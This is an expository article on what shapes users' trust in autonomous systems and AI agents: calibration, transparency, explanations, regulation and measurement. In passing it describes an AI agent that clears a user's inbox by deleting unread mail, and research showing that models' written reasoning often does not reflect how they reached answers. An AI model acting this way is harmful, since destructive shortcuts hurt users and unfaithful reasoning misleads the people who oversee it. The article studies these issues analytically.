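# Trust in autonomous systems: what users' beliefs about helpfulness and safety depend on

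## What it means to trust an autonomous system

Trust in an autonomous system is a user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe when the outcome is uncertain. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a person who does not spell out each step. Autonomous systems include self-driving cars, delivery robots, and AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Trust matters because people stop checking a system that needs checking if they trust it too much, and miss out on help if they trust it too little.

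Most of the vocabulary of trust applies to a driver who is deciding whether to look at her phone while her car steers itself on a motorway. Her trust is the belief that the car will hold its lane and brake in time, or the attitude she has built on that belief. The car's trustworthiness is how well it actually does these things, whatever she thinks of it. If she looks down, she is relying on the car. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system, by using it or leaving it unchecked. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Calibration is the match between her trust and what the car can do. Overtrust means she expects more than the car's performance supports, and undertrust means she expects less. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the car when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, which is difficult because she has to tell the difference in time to act.

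Her trust is also warranted only if it comes from how the car actually drives. Trust that comes from a handsome dashboard is unwarranted, even if the car happens to drive well. Carmakers can influence her trust in several ways. Transparency means showing her what the car is doing, what it is about to do, what it can do and how uncertain it is, for instance with a screen that displays every vehicle the sensors have picked up. An explanation is a stated reason for a particular action, such as a message that the car braked for roadworks. User experience is what using the car is like, including its ease, tone of voice, apparent confidence, human likeness and the control it leaves her. Most of the research is about whether these methods produce trust that fits the car or simply more trust.

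### Helpful and safe

Much of that research starts from Lee and See's definition in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that combined studies of pilots, plant operators and drivers with the older literature on trust between people. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help an individual achieve their goals when the individual is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent can be any person or machine that acts on the world on the individual's behalf.

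"Helpful" comes from the reference to goals. The driver wants to reach a particular town and, at the moment, to read a message. A car that drives flawlessly to another town has not helped her. Lee and See add that the question of trust arises only when a person depends on the agent for something she wants, so trusting an agent always means trusting it to do something for someone.

The definition implies safety by referring to vulnerability, although it does not use the word "safe". Vulnerable people have something to lose, and if they view an agent favourably while unsure of the outcome, they must expect that it will not cause that loss. Writers on cars tend to mention safety explicitly. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on self-driving vehicles, describes trust as confidence that the technology will perform a task "accurately, reliably, and safely".

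Helpfulness and safety do not always go together. A self-driving car that won't leave the driveway in light rain is safe but not very helpful. An AI agent that empties a user's crowded inbox by deleting unread emails has quickly done what she asked, but has harmed her. Studies do not always cover both. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) asked people which of two imaginary systems they would trust to give better output, and explained "better" as more correct or more helpful. This wording sensibly helps participants understand the question the same way, but their answers concern helpfulness much more than harm.

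### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See call trust an attitude, drawing on a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude guides an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver may have seen her car hold its lane on forty trips and read that it brakes for stationary traffic (beliefs). She feels at ease with it (attitude) and intends to read a message on the next straight stretch (intention). She then reads it (behaviour), unless something stops her, such as a child spilling a drink in the back seat.

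Trust is an attitude based on beliefs about a system. It involves both an evaluation of those beliefs and feeling, so two drivers who know the same facts about a car may still trust it to different degrees. People often treat belief and attitude as the same thing in ordinary speech, which causes fewer problems than confusing either with behaviour. If a researcher defines trust as using the system, then everything else that affects use (workload, how well the person follows what is going on, how good she thinks she is at the job) also counts as trust.

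People may trust a system but not use it. Lee and See mention operators who intend to use an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Their review also describes experiments by Lee and Neville Moray in which operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the controller tended to run the plant by hand, while those with little self-confidence tended to use the controller. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but then neglected the automated aids more.

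People may also use a system without trusting it. An operator may run a controller she doubts, even though the plant runs somewhat worse, in order to learn how it behaves. An office worker may use an AI agent because her employer provides no other way to file an expense claim. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) make the same point about colleagues in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. An employee may cooperate with someone he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that person for any harm done, and to an onlooker this looks like trust. Usage figures alone are therefore poor evidence of what users believe.

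### Willingness to be vulnerable

Mayer and colleagues, who were writing about managers and co-workers, place trust at a different point in the chain, as an intention. They define it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the second party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. They separate this willingness from the act of taking a risk, which follows from it, and from mere prediction. For example, an employee may know for certain that his boss punishes whoever brings bad news, but he keeps bad news to himself because he is unwilling to be vulnerable to that punishment.

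On this account, trust depends partly on a person's general propensity to trust and partly on three qualities they perceive in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to others, so a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of choosing a mentor. A mentor with ability and integrity but no particular attachment to the junior employee might use the employee's admitted mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor without ability might damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people the wrong things. The lack of any one quality can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues allow that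 people sometimes trust without all three.

The two most cited definitions of trust in studies of AI describe different things, one an attitude and the other an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, trace much of the field's confusion to this difference. In their example, a motorist says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road. She expresses a trusting attitude without intending to rely on the system. They reconcile the two definitions by saying that people weigh the attitude against perceived risk to form an intention. They use "risk" in an unusual sense that covers what a person expects to gain or lose by doing without the system. The motorist may therefore think well of the navigation system but still prefer the road she knows.

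Benevolence and integrity fit a mentor more easily than a machine. In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) therefore translated the three grounds into properties that a technology without a will could have. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) developed the definitions in *Trust in a specific technology* and tested a questionnaire based on them. Ability becomes functionality, meaning that the technology has the features the task needs. Integrity becomes reliability, meaning that it works consistently. Benevolence becomes helpfulness, meaning only that the technology offers adequate and responsive help, for example through a help menu. A pilot handing over to an autopilot needs to consider only whether it is capable of flying, whereas with a co-pilot she would also consider willingness.

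The translation works well for a spreadsheet but less well for a system that acts. Someone who gives an AI agent access to her bank account is likely to worry more about whether it will act in her interest than whether it has a good help menu. That concern is closer to what Mayer and colleagues meant by benevolence. *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) noted that researchers were already measuring trust in technology with both human and technical terms, that both seemed to work, and that it was unclear when to use which.

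### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

If trust guides reliance, trust that doesn't fit the system should lead to bad reliance. Lee and See describe two kinds of bad reliance, using terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, usually because the person has unknowingly violated an assumption the automation depends on. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting capabilities the automation has, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

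People who are more inclined to trust machines may be less likely to misuse them. Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency towards automation. In one condition of their experiment, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. In their review, Lee and See call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. One experiment is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask how well people's trust fits the machine as well as how much they trust it.

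The simplest of Lee and See's three measures of fit is calibration, the correspondence between trust and capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, good calibration falls along the diagonal. A driver above the diagonal trusts the car too much and looks away when it needs watching. A driver below it trusts the car too little and grips the wheel when the car would have coped alone. Lee and See call this lower region distrust, but undertrust is the safer word, because distrust can also mean believing that the other party may act against one's interests, and a person can trust too little without believing that.

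Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a car completes 99 of 100 trips without needing rescue in dry weather and 61 of 100 in snow, while its driver expects 82 and 78. Averaged over equal numbers of dry and snowy trips, her expectation is exactly right, at 80. But her trust hardly changes when the car's capability changes a lot, so she will watch the road too closely in dry weather and not closely enough in snow.

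Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the car's lane-keeping but doubt its automatic parking, while low functional specificity would mean she has one opinion of the whole car. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops when fog comes down and recovers when the fog lifts. With low temporal specificity, it changes only with the car's long-run record. People are capable of at least functional specificity. In studies of simulated process plants that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

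*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes decision aids, where users must judge case by case how far to rely on the system, from self-driving systems, which users must choose whether to trust as a whole. This distinction is useful but a little too sharp. A driver who can take back the wheel at any time may trust the car on a straight road but not at the exit, and she is better off for doing so. The distinction holds best where the user cannot easily step in, as with a driverless bus or an AI agent that works overnight.

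Even perfectly calibrated trust in a system does not guarantee a good decision, because the user can still misjudge the alternative. Wisniewski and colleagues show this with a commuter whose outdated navigation system proposes a detour. If he stays on the motorway, he will most likely reach work slightly early. The detour could be faster or slower, since many other drivers may be taking it too. In their analysis, he should stay on the motorway. But if he has too little confidence in his own sense of the traffic, he takes the detour, even though he judges the navigation system quite accurately. The same comparison can also favour a machine, since a mediocre self-driving car may still drive better than a person who can barely stay awake. To judge whether reliance was appropriate, we therefore need to know how the person would have done alone.

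Whether trust is warranted depends on its cause, not its level. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a polished interface and an accurate model often go together, since both come from a large budget. A user who trusts the model because of its interface may therefore trust it about the right amount. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model got worse.

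### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think that all of this misuses the word "trust". Their argument goes back to Annette Baier. *Before and beyond trust*, a paper on medical AI, describes her view: one person trusts another to do something when she believes that the other has the knowledge and skill to do it and goodwill towards her, and trusting makes her vulnerable to the other. Without the goodwill, there is only reliance, which in this debate means a state of confident expectation, not the behaviour of using a system. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes a breach of trust between people as a betrayal, and the failure of something merely relied on as a disappointment. For example, a walker whose foot goes through a rotten bridge may be hurt and angry, but the bridge has not betrayed her.

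Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the argument to AI using three philosophical accounts of trust. On the affective account, trust requires a trustee with feelings or motives towards the person who trusts, and AI has none. The normative account requires a trustee who can be held responsible, and AI cannot be. AI does meet the conditions of the rational account, which treats trust as reasonable expectation, but Ryan holds that this account describes a form of reliance, not trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that talk of trusting an AI tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, since only they can answer for it.

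One reply is that the objection sets too high a standard even for trust between people. McKnight and colleagues consider a patient choosing a brain surgeon. Nearly every surgeon means well, so the patient's trust depends mostly on skill, which a machine can also have. The example shows that competence is a large part of trust but not that it is enough, because the patient can take good intentions for granted only in someone who has intentions.

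Trust in AI is better explained by commitment than by goodwill. Jacovi and colleagues, who build on the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, treat it as the belief that the system will keep to a contract. The contract may be written or merely understood, and may concern accuracy, privacy or fair treatment. It applies to a particular context. For example, a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples unlike those in its training data. The contract implies that the developer is obliged to deliver what people were led to expect, so a user who feels let down has more grounds for complaint than someone who merely relied on a bridge to hold. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion attribute obligations to the system itself. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises their view that a thing is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its obligations. For an AI system, these come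 from the functions its designers gave it and from functions that developed through a record of successful performance. On this view, goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but is not required for it.

An experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, described by Lee and See, also offers some evidence on whether people's attitudes to machines behave like trust. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some were told they were delegating to an automatic controller and others to another operator, but the same controller did the work in both cases. In both groups, trust fell quickly when performance declined. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed human, but there was no such effect with the machine. Trust was also more closely related to delegation when the partner was a machine.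 People's attitude to a controller thus seems to respond to failure much as trust in a colleague does, but without depending on how they think the other party sees them, though the experiment does not establish which of the two attitudes should be called trust.

Whether a philosopher calls a driver's expectation trust or confident reliance matters little for explaining why she looks away from the road. Under either name, the expectation can be too high, and it affects what she does. The dispute matters more for questions of blame. Ryan warns that calling machines trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages users to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. Defenders of the contractual view concede much of this, since the party with obligations to the user is usually a company. Their view also requires that someone be able to say what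 the contract is. A carmaker can state on which roads and in what weather its system will drive, but the maker of an AI agent that accepts any written instruction has a much harder time saying what it has promised, so its users have less to hold it to.

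## Theories of how trust forms, and the arguments for and against transparency

If a maker cannot say exactly what it has promised, users must form their expectations from other evidence. Someone who gives an AI agent access to her email may have read the product page, watched the agent file a few receipts, heard a colleague complain about it and noticed that it writes well. Watching it file receipts gives her good evidence of how it will handle the next one, but its prose style, which is hardly evidence at all, may well affect her expectations more. Theories of how trust forms are attempts to explain what information people could use, what they actually use, and how a maker could bring the two closer together.

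### What users can know about a system

Lee and See, following earlier work by Lee and Moray, divide the information into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how the system works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the user is using it for that. A driver knows something about her car's performance if she has seen it hold its lane on forty trips. She knows something about its process if she knows that it finds the lane by detecting the painted lines, and about its purpose if she has read in the manual that the lane-keeping system is for motorways.

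Each kind of knowledge supports predictions that the others don't. Forty good trips suggest that the next will go well, as long as the road is similar. If the driver knows that the car uses painted lines to steer, she can expect trouble where roadworks have scraped them off, even if the car has never failed. She can learn from the manual to avoid country lanes without knowing the car's record or how it works.

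Lee and See match performance, process and purpose to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues think people look for in one another. Purpose is hard to match to benevolence because a machine has no intentions towards anyone. Lee and See reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so users' trust in its purpose will often depend on whether anyone has told them what those intentions were.

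Users can also infer one kind of information from another, for example by guessing the mechanism from the behaviour. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with one, and Lee and See think this explains why trust in automation sometimes survives a fault and sometimes collapses. There is less direct evidence about machines. In one study by Lee and Moray, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust on separate scales for performance and process. Changes in how well the plant ran mostly affected the performance rating, while the presence of a fault had its largest effect on the process rating. People therefore seem to distinguish between the two, at least when they are asked to rate them separately.

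Bonnie Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as it does between romantic partners, from predictability through dependability to faith. She and Moray later observed the reverse. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose, before they had any record of its performance. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed stages and depends on whatever information is available. For most products, the maker's claims are the first information available.

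### How information becomes trust

People take in this information through three processes, which Lee and See call analytic, analogical and affective. In the analytic process, a user estimates how likely the system is to succeed and how bad a failure would be. Perhaps people should decide this way, but Lee and See doubt that they often do, since even experts seldom make such calculations consciously.

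The analogical route takes less effort. The user puts the system in a category and gives it the trust she gives to other members. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation and gossip also affect trust this way. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false alarms, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

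On the affective route, trust is a feeling that rises when the system meets expectations and falls when it violates them. Lee and See draw on gambling experiments in which healthy players began to avoid risky choices, and showed a stress response in their skin when considering them, before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex reasoned normally but played much worse. These experiments tested choices between gambles rather than reliance on a machine, so they make an affective route plausible but do not show that it governs trust in automation.

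Lee and See believe that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. If they are right, accurate information from a maker can fail to change users' trust, while something irrelevant changes it easily. They cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on its speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. But feelings are sometimes a reasonable response to evidence. A boiler operator interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff had judged his furnace by its sound and the colour of its fire. He felt uneasy once computerisation took him away from both, and his unease was fair because he had lost evidence about the furnace.

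Trust also affects what evidence a user gets. An operator can't see how an automatic pump controller behaves unless she lets it run the pump. A slightly sceptical operator runs the pump by hand and gets no evidence that might change her mind, while a slightly more hopeful one gains experience with the controller and, if it works well, comes to trust it more. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. The effect of a fault on trust is also spread over time, and Lee and Moray modelled the fall and recovery with an equation.

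### The user, the situation and the interface

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experiments of the following decade in *Trust in Automation* (2015), which shares its main title with Lee and See's review. They divide trust into three layers by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's difficulty, the workload, the risk, and the user's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust has two parts, one based on the system's reputation and the user's experience with similar products, and the other on her experience using the system itself.

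A maker has little influence over the first two layers of trust. It can affect the learned layer by improving the system or by changing how the system looks and communicates. According to Hoff and Bashir, ease of use, appearance, transparency and the user's degree of control all affect how people perceive performance. Comparisons between two groups of users can also mislead, because the groups may differ in trust before either has used the machine. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) finds that research on AI is converging on a similar division between the system, the user and the context of use.

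Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to express the factors that affect users' trust as an equation. How trustworthy a user thinks a system is depends on her experience of using it and on how she perceives its technical qualities. *A Matter of Trust* (2021), a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists nine of these qualities: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Trust depends on whether the user thinks each is good enough for the context and its risks. Most listeners will accept a music app that picks one bad song in ten, but the same error rate may not be good enough in a diagnostic system.

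NIST offered the equation to illustrate which factors contribute to trust and hoped that further research would fill in the rest, so nobody can use it to calculate a level of trust from measurements. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, and the notice gives no reason. Because the draft counts user experience towards *perceived* trustworthiness, it allows for trust that comes from a polished interface.

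### Trust with the right cause

Stanton and Jensen describe what moves trust. Jacovi and colleagues ask what ought to move it, and their account has four steps.

A user can trust a model only if she sees a risk, meaning an outcome she considers both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who relies on a credit score, for example, knows that the applicant might default. Someone who already knows the answer to a question isn't depending on the model, so asking whether she trusts it doesn't measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues took seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models and sorted them by how much effort the task takes and how much a mistake matters. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust.

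The second step is the contract, the particular thing the user trusts the model to do. They insist that researchers state it, because evidence for one contract may be useless for another. A test showing that a model is equally accurate for two racial groups supports trust that it won't discriminate, but doesn't show whether it keeps data private. They take a list of possible contracts from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which came before the AI Act and include human oversight, privacy and accountability.

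When the contract is that the model is correct, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust requires the user to be able to tell the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and is not really trust in the model's overall ability. Their example is a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. To use invented numbers, suppose it predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and is right about 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. Once an explanation reveals this, the loan officer can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed. She will then be right 90 per cent of the time, although the model's own accuracy is still 50 per cent.

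In this example, a table of error rates by type of applicant would be a sufficient explanation, even though it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. A reliable confidence score would also be sufficient, as Jacovi and colleagues point out in a footnote. People who defend explanation often have this benefit in mind, but they offer an account of the model's reasoning, which may not provide it.

The third step is to ask whether trust is warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The same goes for distrust, which is a good outcome if the model can't fulfill its contract. But trust can pass this test and still be badly calibrated. If a driver's trust rose and fell with her car's ability but always stayed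 well above it, she would still look away from the road too often.

Warranted trust is intrinsic when it comes from visible reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process must match her own idea of how such decisions should be made. Either condition can fail. A small decision tree is easy to read, but if it diagnoses a disease she knows nothing about, she can't judge whether its steps are sensible. She may not need to understand the whole mechanism, however. It could be enough to learn that a text classifier ignores the number of commas.

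Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The observations may come from actual use, test sets or an expert who has examined the model on the user's behalf. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation. A car's excellent record on dry roads supports trusting it on dry roads, but not in the snow where a user may do most of her driving. In Lee and See's terms, intrinsic trust rests on process and extrinsic trust mostly on performance.

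### The argument that transparency makes trust fit

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They recommend showing the system's past performance, purpose and intermediate results, and simplifying its algorithms where possible. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, claims that work on transparent, explainable, certified and verified systems all ultimately aims for appropriate trust. His example is an unmanned vehicle trying to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator doesn't know how the vehicle plans its route, but if it displays its estimated chance of escape, he can decide whether to step in.

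The argument behind this advice has four premises:

1. A system does better in some conditions than in others, and the difference follows a pattern.
2. The maker can show users this pattern, or enough of the system's workings for them to infer it.
3. Users notice and understand what the maker shows them.
4. They then trust the system more where it is competent and less where it is not.

If all four premises hold, trust will fit the system. The second is harder to satisfy than it looks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that modern neural networks were often wrong when their confidence was high, and displaying such confidence scores can mislead users. Engineers can check the second premise without involving users, but the last one needs to be tested on people. An experimenter can show the system's limits to one group and not to another, and see whether the first group's trust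 differs more between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) sets up a test of this kind with lay users, and predicts that exposing the model's limits will calibrate trust best.

Some older evidence only partly supports the premise. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with a computer program that gave expert advice. Information about the program helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

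A stronger version of the argument says that transparency is necessary. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, if nobody who deals with a system understands it, people will either accept it blindly or reject it outright, even if it is perfectly safe. That goes too far, because people can also learn from experience when to trust a system. A driver can learn that her car handles rain but not snow, and adjust her trust, without knowing why. Transparency matters most where learning from experience is slow or harmful, for instance because the system fails rarely and severely.

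### The argument in European law

The European Union's AI Act builds this argument into its rules for high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations or professionals who use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and which foreseeable circumstances could create risks. Most of this information concerns purpose and performance. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain outputs, but only where applicable.

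Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. So the legislators knew that people may defer to a machine despite what they have learned about it. Part of their remedy is to make people aware of this tendency, and that again assumes that people act on information they receive.

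These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The two articles also don't cover cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, or an AI agent that sorts someone's private inbox, which is not a high-risk system.

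### The argument that explanations mislead

The opposing argument concerns explanations in particular. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, make a version of it. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Checking an explanation takes time and knowledge that users often lack.
2. Users who do not check it still take it as a sign that the system is competent.
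3. Wrong outputs can come with explanations as convincing as those for right ones, and the explanation may not reflect what caused the output.

Explanations will therefore raise trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones. The second premise is the one to test on users. If it holds, an empty explanation should raise trust about as much as a real one. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people reported similar trust whether the explanations were genuine or placebos with no useful information. They also cite an analysis of the free-text reasons that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave for recommending brain-scan protocols. Fluent, detailed reasons seemed to invite deference even when the recommendation was wrong.

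Researchers can test the third premise without any users. Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the parameters of image-recognition models and found that some popular explanation methods still produced much the same picture of which parts of an image the model was supposedly using. Those pictures can't have shown what the model had learned. In an example from Cynthia Rudin, a method produced almost the same highlighted picture to explain why a photograph of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a flute. Similarly, Miles Turpin and colleagues argue that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often fails to capture how they reached the answer.

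The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest. The first is strongest when the maker shows where a system succeeds and fails, and the second when a system gives reasons for a single output. An AI agent provides transparency when it logs the files it opened and the messages it sent, and the user can check that log against her files and outbox. If the agent explains why it sent the messages, she usually has nothing to check the explanation against. Afroogh and colleagues themselves recommend tamper-resistant logs for agents because they doubt that an explanation written afterwards can capture what several interacting agents did.

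### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues go further and list the idea that explanations can calibrate users' trust among the field's false assumptions. They limit this claim to explanations produced after the fact for complex models, usually with the help of a second, simpler model, and exclude models simple enough to read directly.

Besides citing experiments, critics of transparency argue that an explanation faithful to a complex model is too complicated for users, while one that users can follow is incomplete or false. This is a real problem for describing the entire mechanism, but much less of a problem for a short statement like "this model is usually wrong about self-employed applicants", which may be true.

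Using a second model to explain an opaque one leads to a regress. If the second model matches the first completely, the first was never opaque and needed no explaining. If it matches only partly, we need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. I don't think this will trouble many users. People use road maps that leave out most of the road without needing a second map to explain the first. A partial explanation can be useful as long as people know roughly where it stops being accurate.

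The best answer to the experimental part of Afroogh and colleagues' case is that an explanation's effect depends on what it contains and how people receive it. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations improved people's decisions about relying on an AI when they showed where and why it might fail. It also cites Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance with "cognitive forcing", making users engage with the problem before they could accept the machine's answer. Afroogh and colleagues accept something close to this, saying that real calibration needs safeguards such as making users ask why a recommendation might be wrong. Their evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that explanations do not reliably calibrate trust when users merely receive them.

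However, users may dislike and distrust this remedy. According to a study that Afroogh and colleagues quote, when the AI's predictions were wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the interface users trusted most could therefore reject the one that helped them most when the AI was wrong.

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test and certify AI systems, much as doctors used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust by way of an expert, and it suits users who could never judge the system themselves. But a certificate describes how a system performs across many cases. A loan officer has to decide about one applicant, and for that she needs some sign of whether the model is wrong about that applicant.

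### Whether well-fitted trust is the right goal

Both arguments assume that trust should fit the system. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question that goal. By bidirectional alignment they mean, roughly, that people and AI systems each adjust to reach a shared understanding of a problem. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about the distance, but the decision still went badly.

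Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only in what decision theorists call a small world, where the options, possible outcomes and goal are all known, so someone can say whether the AI's output was correct. In a large world, some of these are unknown or change along the way, and the AI may change what the user wants. Accepting a recommendation is also only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject advice will miss all of this. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options.

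The hiker's trouble is best explained by an unstated contract. The tool's contract was to find the shorter path, but she treated it as a promise to get her home safely. If trust is the belief that a system will be helpful and safe, she overtrusted the tool, because she relied on it for safety, which it had never assessed. Trust is still involved when AI helps at a higher level, because a hiker who lets a tool list her options is vulnerable to whatever it omits.

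Benk and Sokol argue that researchers use calibration beyond the problems it suits, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. They do not say that trust is irrelevant. They are probably right, and their point limits what experiments can show. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only when they know the right answer, so they tend to choose tasks that have one. But someone who asks an AI agent to plan her move to another city may never find out whether a different plan would have been better. She can still judge whether the agent kept to her budget and whether it raised any options she had missed.

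## How trust is measured

Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching what they do with it. Questionnaires are meant to measure the belief or attitude itself. Behavioural measures record reliance, from which researchers must infer trust. Neither approach has a standard instrument. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a guide for people who test military AI systems, mentions more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

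### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report that became a journal article in 2000. People rate twelve statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the negative statements, so that a 2 for "deceptive" counts as a 6, and then average all twelve.

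Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to base theirs on what people mean by the word. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them narrow a long list of words to 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. In a third study, participants rated how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers based the questionnaire's twelve statements on the resulting clusters of words.

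These participants judged words rather than a machine they had used. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, note that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. For example, the first group of students judged "familiarity" unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. The final scale includes a statement about being familiar with the system, so a driver who has spent three years with an unreliable car gains points for trust by knowing the car well.

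The questionnaire may also bias the answers. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. Its layout may contribute, since five negative statements come first and seven positive ones follow. Someone who gives every statement a 6 without reading it will score 4.3, slightly above the midpoint of 4. That imbalance is too small to explain much, but the fixed order also lets the early statements influence answers to the later ones. The bias matters less when comparing two groups who fill in the same form than when using an average above 4 as evidence that people trust a system.

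Averaging all twelve ratings also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had some evidence for this, because the closer people rated a word to trust, the further they rated it from distrust, with a correlation of about -0.95. But those ratings were of words, and a person's attitude to a system can still be mixed. Someone may be confident that an AI agent will book the right flight but suspicious of what it does with her passport details.

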